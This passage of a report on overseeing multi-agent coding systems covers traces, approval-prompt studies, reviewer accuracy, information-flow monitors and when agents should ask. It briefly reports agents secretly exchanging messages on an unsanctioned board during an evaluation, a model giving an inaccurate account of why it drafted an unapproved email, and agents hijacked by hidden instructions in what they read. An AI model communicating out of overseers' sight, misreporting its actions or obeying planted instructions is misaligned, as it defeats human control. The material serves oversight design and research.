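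Once a workflow is running, it takes no new instructions from the user and pauses only for permission prompts and usage limits. Anthropic advises anyone who wants to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow. The engineer could run one workflow to search the services and draft changes, then read the results before starting another to test and release the changes.

An engineer who keeps the script can reuse her review of it. Claude Code saves each run's script to a file, which the user can compare with an earlier version or turn into a command for later use. *RLM Implementations vs llm-do* contrasts this kind of versioned code with recursive programs that write new code for every question and then discard it. Engineers can test and review versioned code like any other software, even if a model wrote it. After checking a script on five services, the engineer can run it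 on the other 35. The agents it starts may still behave differently each time, so her approval covers how the work is divided but not the results.

### Following a run as a graph

recursive-flow stores the run as a graph, with each question, action, result and wait as a separate node attached to its agent, whereas a flat log mixes the steps of many agents together. The engineer can pause the run, open any agent and read what it received. She can also return to an earlier point, make a change and continue from there. If she noticed that the invoicing search had found nothing, she could go back to that step and add the missing folder, leaving the other 39 services alone.

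In one of the library's demonstrations, a root agent asked three subagents to write the page, the styling and the program for a small animation. After all three finished, the root ran its own checks and found that the page had named its drawing area "boids" while the program looked for "boidsCanvas". Each file was reasonable by itself, and the fault appeared only when the root checked them together. The graph records how this happened, but the root found the fault by checking the files instead of relying on its subagents' reports.

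These are the library author's own examples, and they are small. The animation took four agents and 29 nodes. The library task, with 1,200 actions each followed by a result, would produce at least 2,400 nodes. Nobody would watch them all, so a graph is most useful once the engineer has a reason to check a particular part of it, such as an objection from a critic or a report with no evidence attached.

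### Letting one agent write

Another remedy is to let many agents read but only one write. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, for example, can search and read files but can't edit them. The reading agents return their findings, and one agent drafts all the changes. An engineer then has one history of edits to follow, and an agent that writes both the page and the program is less likely to give the same drawing area two names.

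Anthropic recommends a related separation for security, which it calls quarantine. Agents that read untrusted public content can't take privileged actions, and other agents act on their reports. This keeps the privileged agents from reading the untrusted text directly, though a hijacked reading agent could still send them a misleading report.

A single writer is slower than 40 working in parallel, and it still depends on the readers' reports. If the invoicing agent had been a reader, its report of "library not in use" would have misled the writer just as it misled the root. Separate drafts with one committer are probably better for work as divisible as the library task. A single writer makes more sense when the changes have to fit together closely.

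### What a trace should record

To reconstruct any of this afterwards, a reviewer needs a trace, which is the stored record of which agent did what, with which inputs and results, and who started it. The table lists the trace's main fields for one step of the invoicing agent's work.

| Field | Example | What the engineer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Library task, run 12 | Which records belong together |
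| Step and parent step | Step 310, under step 294 | Where the step sits in the tree |
| Agent and version | Invoicing agent, version 3 | Which software ran |
| Instruction received | "Find every use of the old library", word for word | What the parent asked for |
| Authority | Started by the finance agent, read-only | What it was allowed to do, and on whose behalf |
| Tool call | Text search in the code folder | Exactly what the agent did |
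| Result | 640 files searched, no matches | What it found, before anyone summarized it |
| Status | Finished on the second attempt | Whether an earlier attempt left anything behind |
| Answer returned | "Library not in use" | What the parent received |

Recording each step's parent, the step that started it, turns a list of steps into a tree. A program can then follow the chain from the proposed deletion down to the search it depends on.

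The status matters because agents sometimes restart. When an agent in a Claude Code workflow stalls, a new attempt begins without the old transcript, but the first attempt's file changes remain. If the trace kept only the successful attempt, a reader couldn't tell where those changes came from.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already provides much of this structure. It records each step as a span, with an identifier and a link to its parent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. A span's name shows what it records, as in "invoke_agent" followed by the agent's name. The conventions still have "Development" status, so the fields may change. The workflow span was added in version 1.41, according to the database company Greptime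 (2026).

The OpenTelemetry standard includes fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for a tool call's arguments. As TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out, these fields identify the software but don't record who authorized the agent or under what limits. OpenClaw records some of this missing information, namely a subagent's role and the scope of its control, when the subagent starts. Developers using OpenTelemetry would need to add similar fields.

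Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells developers to mark the parent span as failed when a tool call fails, so that an error deep in the tree is visible higher up. This wouldn't have exposed the invoicing problem, because a search that finds nothing still completes without an error, and its span would show success.

### How far the record can be trusted

Even a complete trace doesn't identify the cause of a failure. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the language model often placed the original error earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. Finding the cause is hard partly because a failure can have several. Invoicing stopped because an agent searched too few folders, another passed on its answer without the evidence, and the root proposed a deletion on that basis. Correcting any of these three errors might have prevented the failure.

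A more practical test is to change one step and run the rest again. With a saved graph, the engineer could supply the missing folder, rerun from that point in a sandbox and see whether the root still proposes the deletion. Because models don't always respond the same way twice, she would need to run it several times with the change and several times without it. That takes time, but it produces better evidence than asking another model to read the log and identify the cause.

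An agent's account of its reasons needs more caution than the harness's record of its actions. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the action. Claude told Michael and Roesner that it had inferred permission for the unapproved email draft, but the browser log marked the call as exempt, which is enough to explain why no prompt appeared.

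Stated reasons can still be useful as leads. If the invoicing agent wrote "configuration files rarely matter, so I'll search only the code", the engineer would know to check the configuration files. If it wrote "I searched everything", she would have to compare that with the list of files it opened. A trace should therefore store an agent's reasons separately from what the harness observed, and let a reviewer move between the two.

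A trace that records only what parents and subagents pass to each other would also miss messages sent through other channels. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board during a July cyber evaluation. To catch such exchanges, the harness has to log every network connection and every use of shared storage, regardless of what the agents report. The 49 agents in the library task, for example, might share a package store and a test database, and they could pass messages through either.

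## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

A trace, a proposal and an approval prompt all depend on a person noticing when something is wrong. When researchers showed people agents' work with known faults, people missed many of the faults, often while confident in their judgement. They did much better in some experiments than in others.

### Anthropic's test with one dangerous command

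The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which ran it before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

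Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The table shows how their decisions overlapped. Anthropic published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
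| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to auto mode. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People might do better if they saw only the cases a reviewer had singled out, but in this test the dangerous command arrived among routine ones.

The results also suggest approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. In the library task, the request to delete the old library comes last, after 80 others. The engineer could answer it another day, when rested, but rest would probably have raised these testers' refusal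 rate only to about 17%.

These figures call for caution, partly because Anthropic sells the reviewer that won the comparison. Its announcement omits the commands and the number of harmless prompts each side refused. That number matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, such as by clicking faster.

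The testers also had no stake in the code, whereas engineers know their own systems better and have reason to protect them. The testers judged only one kind of request, a single command whose danger should have been obvious. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about how well people judge a proposal with evidence attached.

### Approval rates and habits

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell carelessness from good judgement, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts.

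Users' settings are clearer evidence, because they show how many decisions users have chosen not to make. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those percentages are of all users or only of users with rules. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

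Practitioners' own accounts are more favorable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at risky requests (those to write, delete or gain higher privileges).

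Volunteers answered the survey, and nobody checked their answers against their actual behavior. One of the 18 people interviewed said that users can't really tell what subagents are doing or which instructions the subagents are following. So even users who read approval prompts carefully may lack the facts to judge a request from deep in a task tree.

### Harm in sessions with manual approval

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every level of severity Anthropic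 tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the systems flag each kind. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, which reverses the ranking. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones, the percentages can't show which mode does less harm.

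Users also choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that an allow-rule let through without a person judging them. The result fits Anthropic's claim that auto mode prevents harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with testers.

### Confidence and automation bias

Some of the misses probably reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence, which researchers studied long before language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies a related idea to agents, the irony of automation, which holds that the more capable a system becomes, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. One reason is that people who no longer do the routine work lose the practice they need when it goes wrong.

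*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how people check a coding agent's work when nothing signals a fault. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in two. The researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

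Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

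Participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. A rating was informative when compared with the same person's usual rating, but not when compared with other people's ratings. Asking "How thoroughly did you check this?" on a review screen might therefore be more useful than asking "How sure are you?", although people might answer differently if they knew their answer mattered.

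Programming skill helped, too. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The result still suggests that the firm should send the invoicing proposal to someone who knows invoicing rather than to its most frequent user of agents.

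Supervising an agent as it works can also narrow a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that operate a computer through its screen, on websites designed to manipulate users. Oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But the people overseeing were more vulnerable to tricks outside the agent's immediate path. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missing actions as the screen changed.

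### Fewer requests

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% supports this, but it compares different points in a session. Ting Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comes closer to testing the remedy because two of its groups received different numbers of prompts about the same agent. None of its participants worked in the software industry.

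In one comparison, people who reviewed fewer requests spent longer on each but showed no sign of making better decisions. One group of 34 people approved or refused all 18 actions in a simulated day. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight routine actions and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that went beyond the assigned tasks. The first group approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and the second approved 46.1%, even though most of its requests were overreaching. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for the first (each group's average total time divided by its number of prompts).

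The simulated day was too short to tire anyone much, so asking less often might still help in long sessions. But the experiment casts doubt on the hope that people will judge well once software has removed the routine cases. An automated reviewer that passes an exception to a person should explain why it didn't allow the action.

Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because it wasn't part of the task. Excluding that action, the two groups approved 32% and 40%.

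A third group of 35 people first wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. In 56 of these cases, the participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take that action, but participants still approved 24 of them.

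Yan can't say why this group approved more. Its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. The study also added some members after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar among the earlier participants alone. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a firm can't judge a permission system by asking users whether they feel in charge.

Research on computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, also suggests that the amount of human involvement is the wrong target. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, 2026) concludes that supervision should show people the moments that need judgement early enough for them to act. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes that study as finding that the choice of oversight strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered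 than on whether they could correct them. That favors preventing bad requests, for instance with read-only credentials and validation, over relying on a reviewer to catch them.

### Visible effects, and harm from several permitted steps

Showing people what a request would do is the best-supported remedy here. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the fullest display approved less than half as many harmful requests as those who saw a short description. They also answered 81.7% of questions about the requests correctly, compared with 57.1% for those who saw the short description.

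However, participants blocked somewhat more legitimate work with the fullest display, approving 85.8% of harmless requests compared with 91.7% with the short description. Their reported workload on a standard questionnaire also rose from 27.3 to 43.0. An engineer could manage that workload for a few important changes, but probably not for 1,200.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that raw records of an agent's actions and file changes don't ensure effective oversight, and that interfaces should organize them around what the user expected the agent to do. Hossain and colleagues' display does this by quoting the user's original restriction above the proposed action.

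The restriction matters most when the harm comes from a combination of permitted steps. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden address, is evident from the request itself. A reviewer can recognize a cumulative violation, such as sending the auditor the raw invoices in report.csv, only by relating the request to earlier events.

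In a task tree, different agents may request steps that together cause harm. Suppose the invoicing agent asks to copy 50 real invoices into a test database that all the agents share. Hours later, the payroll agent asks to upload the database to an outside testing service that the firm uses every week. An engineer who approves both requests sends customers' data out of the firm.

To detect such combinations, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what each tool call actually did and ignores the agent's account of it. Whenever an agent writes a file, the monitor assumes that the file may contain anything from the inputs used to make it. If L(z) is the set of sources behind an item z, then a new file z′ made from inputs z₁ to zₖ satisfies

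L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The file sent to the auditor therefore still counts as derived from the raw invoices, whatever its name. Before each consequential action, the monitor compares the action's sources and destination with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

On 120 scripted violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It detected 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. The researchers also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. In 120 runs with hidden malicious instructions, one agent carried out the harmful action 52 times without the gate and 6 times with it. With the gate, the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

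The experiment used small language models on prepared tasks, and the monitor had complete records. When some records were missing, blocking every unknown reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. The experiment also followed one agent at a time, so a monitor for the library task would have to trace data through every store the agents share.

The same method could show the engineer, before she approves the upload, that the database contains real invoices. But a confident statement can itself cause automation bias if it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues gave participants only correct statements, and they say the effect of false ones should be studied next.

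### Plans and whole changes

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic describes this as closer scrutiny, which would be good news for proposals, but the whole gap could arise without any extra care because a plan contains more to disagree with. Suppose a plan involves 16 separate choices and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as the rate for single commands. If her objections are independent, the chance that she objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%.

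A user may also reject a sound plan because reading it made her realize that she wants something else. Such a rejection is useful, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers draft plans with agents partly to settle requirements that an agent would otherwise guess at. But the rejection doesn't show that the user would have noticed an error.

Experiments on plan review have had mixed results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks included booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair poor plans and correct errors, but on some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. Taking part also didn't make their trust match the quality of the outcome, and the researchers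 suspect that plausible plans misled them.

Reviewing finished work raises similar problems. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of a computer-use agent, each with 12 people (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In the first, users could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a record of every step. Even so, the user and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting those that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

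One task was to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section, even though the section's heading was visible on the screen. The invoicing agent's search failed in a similar way. The researchers recommend showing users what an agent looked for but didn't find, and which sources it never opened. A plain list of the agent's actions leaves out this information.

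The second study compared three summaries of completed work. People found the most errors with the summary built around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. These findings are a reason not to rely on a diagram of the task tree to reveal a bad result. The engineer may do better with a list of conditions, such as "someone has searched every file this service loads", each marked as met or unmet.

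The third study tested a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who missed an error were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old interface. With 12 participants these estimates are rough, but they are a reason not to judge a review screen by how quick or convincing it seems.

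*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all its changes for review together. This makes sense for the library task, where the deletion conflicts with other changes. But participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could see a whole function and still left most silent defects in place. None of these experiments presented the same faults both as single requests and as a whole change, so the benefit of grouping remains untested.

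### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a request with a known fault that the software inserts to test whether the reviewer catches it. One reason to plant them is that real faults are rare, and people may stop looking for something they almost never find. The experiments on approval prompts fit this idea, since people caught far more where faults were common.

| Experiment and condition | Requests with a fault | Share of faults that people caught |
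|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The experiments also used different participants, tasks and definitions of a fault, so the table can't isolate the effect of rarity. But it does show why the high rates in short experiments may not carry over to a firm where almost every request is harmless.

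A reviewer who has just caught a planted fault may not stay alert for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. The cause is unclear because they had also had more practice and every group received feedback. None of these experiments tested whether regular planted cases improve people's judgement of agents' requests.

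Even if planted cases don't improve attention, they let a firm measure how often its reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches 5 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, while 50 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. To get enough cases, a firm would have to combine results from several reviewers or many weeks, and each test takes some of a reviewer's time. The committer must also recognize planted proposals and refuse to carry them out, even if a reviewer approves them.

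The planted proposals should contain faults like those the firm most needs to catch. An engineer who spots a command to erase a live database might still approve a deletion based on an empty search result from an agent two levels down, so some of the planted proposals should include that kind of deletion.

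## When an agent should stop and ask, and whom

Reviewers miss faults even when they are paying attention, so an agent should ask a person only questions that are worth the time they take. The agents in the library task could ask before every live change, ask only when they are unsure, or leave the engineer to check a sample of their finished work.

### Four places for a check

In *How to Apply Human Checkpoints Across AI Agent Workflows*, which ITmedia (2026) summarizes, the research firm Gartner compares these options and describes four places for a human check.

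| Place | What happens | When it is worth using | In the library task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The agent presents what it intends to do and waits for explicit approval | A wrong action would cost more than the delay | The engineer approves each live release |
| During a task | The agent pauses at something unclear and continues with the answer | An answer now costs less than rework later | The invoicing agent asks whether an archived copy of the service counts |
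| Before output is released | A person reads finished work before anyone else receives it | The software can reliably hold the output back | The engineer reads the notice that warns customers of downtime |
| By sample afterwards | A person examines a share of completed cases | The firm wants to notice a gradual decline in quality | She rereads 4 of the 40 service reports |

Sampling takes the least work of the four, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular service gets checked. A random sample of 4 reports out of 40 would include the faulty invoicing report one time in ten, and even then the committer might have deleted the library before anyone checked the report.

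GitLab, which makes software for developers, would put the main check earlier still, on the plan. By the time an agent has written code, it has settled its approach, scope and assumptions, and a reviewer may correct mistakes but will rarely reverse a bad plan. GitLab therefore wants a person to approve the approach, the edge cases and the criteria for success before the agent builds anything. In the library task, one criterion might be "account for every library the running service loads". The invoicing agent could still have searched too few folders, but a later reviewer could have checked its report against that criterion.

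### Five triggers

Checking every case at every place would bring back the 1,200 requests, so each check also needs a trigger, a condition that sets it off. ITmedia lists five:

- **Uncertainty.** The agent or the software around it signals low confidence.
- **Subject matter.** The case involves something that policy always sends to a person, such as a legal question or a customer's complaint, however confident the agent seems.
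- **An attempted breach.** The agent tries to do something outside its permissions.
- **Size of impact.** The action exceeds a set limit, such as an amount of money or a volume of data.
- **Random selection.** The software picks a fixed share of completed cases, whatever their risk.

The software should alert a person when an agent tries to exceed its permissions, even if the attempt was blocked. A read-only agent that tries to deploy a new version has either misunderstood its task or taken an instruction from a source it shouldn't have, and it may go on to write a misleading proposal.

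Uncertainty is the only trigger on the list that can depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. Ordinary code can check permissions and amounts and select cases at random, though recognizing a legal question may take a second model. Only random selection could have caught the invoicing search, because the agent was confident, the subject was routine, and a text search breaks no rule and changes nothing.

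A firm can add triggers for contradictions. For example, the harness could stop whenever an agent reports that a library isn't in use but the log of running services lists it. That rule doesn't require the agent to doubt itself, but someone has to think of it in advance.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action contains a harmful error, L the loss if the error goes through, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c the cost of the review and the delay. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the errors that the reviewer misses still go through, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is cheaper when

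p × d × L > c.

Suppose a live change has a 1% chance of a harmful error that would cost the firm $20,000, and that review and delay cost $35. A reviewer who catches 15% of such errors saves an expected $30, which is less than the cost of asking her, while one who catches 80% saves $160. Asking is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 17.5%. Anthropic's testers caught fewer than that (13.6%), and people using Hossain and colleagues' fullest display caught far more (75.8%).

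An action may still be dangerous even when asking for review costs more than it saves. Without review, the expected loss is $200 per change, and a reviewer who catches 15% of bad changes leaves $170 of it in place. The firm can raise d, the share she catches, by giving her better evidence, or it can lower L, the loss from a bad change. If a tested rollback cut L to $500, even a perfect reviewer would save only $5 per change, and the agent could go ahead and report afterwards.

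Gartner's test for whether an action needs a check first compares the cost of a wrong action with the cost of delay. Taken literally, it means the agent should ask here, since $20,000 is far more than $35. But the test leaves out how likely the error is and whether the reviewer would notice it.

The same rule covers questions about what the user wants. Suppose the invoicing agent can't tell whether the task includes an archived copy of the service. It has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, a wrong guess would waste $200 of work, and the engineer has a 95% chance of knowing the answer. Asking would again cost about $35, and would save an expected $57. So an unsure agent may have good reason to ask about something minor, while an agent that is nearly always right may not, even when a mistake would cost a hundred times more.

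Reviewers also refuse harmless actions, which adds a cost. If f is the chance that a reviewer refuses a harmless action and R is what the refusal costs in rework, the rule becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R.

If f is 14%, about the rate for the fullest display, and R is an invented $100, the extra cost is $14, which raises the total from $35 to $49. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors is still well worth asking, but one who catches 20% saves $40, which covers the $35 but not the $49.

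A firm can estimate d from planted test cases, L from past incidents, and p from how often reviewers find real faults, adjusted for the faults they miss. These estimates will be rough, so the rule is most useful for actions far from the break-even point.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, proposes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should be able to name the risk each check controls, and should collect evidence on where reviewers catch real problems and where they only add delay. He allows that a check may be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely step in, a benefit the formula above leaves out.

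### Forty small risks

The rule treats one action at a time, but a task tree produces many. If each of 40 service changes has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error, the chance that at least one contains such an error is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

Reviewing all 40 lowers this to about 8% if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but only to about 29% if she catches 15%.

Each change could also fall below the limit that sends it to a person. With a limit of $25,000 per action, none of these changes would trigger a review, although together they put $800,000 at risk. Spending can also add up this way. If each service-level agent may order up to $500 of test servers without asking, 40 agents that each order $450 worth will spend $18,000 without any of them exceeding its limit.

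Limits therefore have to apply to the whole run as well as to each action. The committer can enforce a limit on the whole run because every side effect passes through it, whereas no subagent can see what the others have done. The committer should deduct an amount from the shared budget before it acts. Otherwise, two requests that arrive at the same time could both pass the check and together exceed the limit.

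The errors may not be independent. The 40 agents run on the same model and receive nearly the same instruction, so one misunderstanding could affect all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that every change is wrong and a 99% chance that none is. The chance of harm falls from 33% to 1%, but the harm would cost $800,000. Committing the changes in batches would help more than reviewing more proposals. If the committer deployed two changes and waited a day before deploying the rest, a fault that showed up within that day would cost only $40,000.

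Gartner (2026) recommends "circuit breakers", which halt agents when they cross a threshold. In a task tree, the breaker has to stop the whole run. If each of the 49 agents stopped only after three blocked actions in a row, as a single agent does in auto mode, the tree could accumulate 98 blocked actions with every agent still running. The harness should count blocked actions across the tree and, when the total reaches the limit, revoke the agents' credentials and cancel any pending commits, because telling 49 agents to stop works only if they all obey.

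### Who should answer

A subagent's question can go to its parent, to a specialist or to a person. The answer should come from someone who has both the relevant information and the right to decide.

| The invoicing agent's question | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Does my task include the archived copy? | The parent, if the engineer's original message settles it; otherwise the engineer |
| What loads this library at run time? | A specialist agent that can read the logs of running services |
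| Why does this setting exist? | Someone who maintains the invoicing service |
| May invoicing go offline for ten minutes tonight? | The person responsible for invoicing |

Sending every question to the parent agent is the easiest arrangement to build, and it gives the engineer fewer questions to answer. The danger is that the parent will answer questions that only the user may decide. A language model asked whether ten minutes offline is acceptable will usually answer, and "yes, downtime outside office hours is fine" sounds reasonable. The invoicing agent then records that it asked and received permission, and the engineer, who knows about the month-end run, never learns that the question came up.

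Instructing parents to pass such questions on would help, but each parent would have to recognize them. The harness can send any question about a live system, money, customers or wider permissions to a person without relying on the parent's judgement. For other questions, it can require the parent to support its answer with a quotation from the user's original message or a link to a file, and forward the question if the parent has neither. The committer should accept an approval only if it carries a person's identity, so that a parent's "yes" counts only as advice.

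A person needs much the same information to answer an agent's question as to judge its proposal. The agent should also state which parts of the task depend on the answer and when each part will need it.

Many of the questions will be duplicates. If 40 agents ask whether they may restart a service during office hours, the harness can combine them into one question that lists the services. The engineer must see this list, because the right answer for the staff canteen's menu page may be wrong for invoicing. The engineer should be able to give one answer for 39 services and treat the last one separately.

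### While the question is open

While one agent waits for an answer, other agents whose work doesn't depend on it can continue as usual. The rest can keep drafting in private copies, as they would while a proposal awaits approval. The parent can start merging the reports it has, as long as it lists the open question alongside the missing reports.

Some questions contain information that other agents need. When the invoicing agent asks about a library that loads through a configuration file, it has found something the other 39 agents probably didn't check for. The harness could pause the deletion and have those agents search their own configuration files. Since isolated subagents can't see one another's work, the parent or the harness has to pass on what one agent finds.

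If nobody answers in time, the software should treat the silence as a refusal. Silence doesn't show that the engineer agreed, or even that she read the question. She might be asleep, or the message might have gone to a colleague who left last year. A system that acts on silence also works at level 6 of the automation scale, whatever its designers call it. An attacker could get an action approved by requesting it while the engineer is asleep.

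When silence counts as a refusal, it should set the work back as little as possible. The proposal stays in storage, so the engineer can approve it the next day if nothing relevant has changed. The trace should record "no answer" separately from "rejected", because a later agent that reads "rejected" may conclude that a person had a reason for refusing.

Waiting for an answer can do damage. If a release has broken invoicing and the agent proposes to restore the old version, invoicing stays broken until someone answers. The cloud provider AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. A default is safe only if a person approved it beforehand for that situation, so that the agent doesn't treat silence as approval. One such default is "if more than 5% of invoices fail within an hour of a release, restore the previous version".

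### Whether agents know when to ask

To pause when it is uncertain, an agent has to notice that it is missing something. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They took descriptions of real software faults, removed details that a programmer would need, and let the agents question a simulated user who had the full description. Agents that asked recovered much of the missing information and fixed more of the faults. But the models were poor at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, so they couldn't be relied on to ask in the right cases. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

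Research on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, is more encouraging for narrow questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' confidence in multiple-choice answers matched their accuracy well when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated on them. The invoicing agent's problem was harder than an exam question because its answer was correct for the files it had searched, and its mistake was in choosing which files to search.

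Even a well-calibrated agent can't rely on its uncertainty alone to decide when to ask, because the person it asks may be no better informed. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model together with a rule for handing cases to an expert, using data that include the expert's answers. The rule can then learn to hand over the cases where the expert does better, which may differ from those where the model is least sure. A firm could apply the same idea to its records of which reviewers caught which faults, though it would need far more cases than most firms have.

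*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code stopped on its own to ask for clarification more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, and that on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at roughly a third of the pauses, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only about one in ten pauses was to get approval for an action. The pattern suggests some awareness of difficulty, but a count of pauses doesn't measure how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't.

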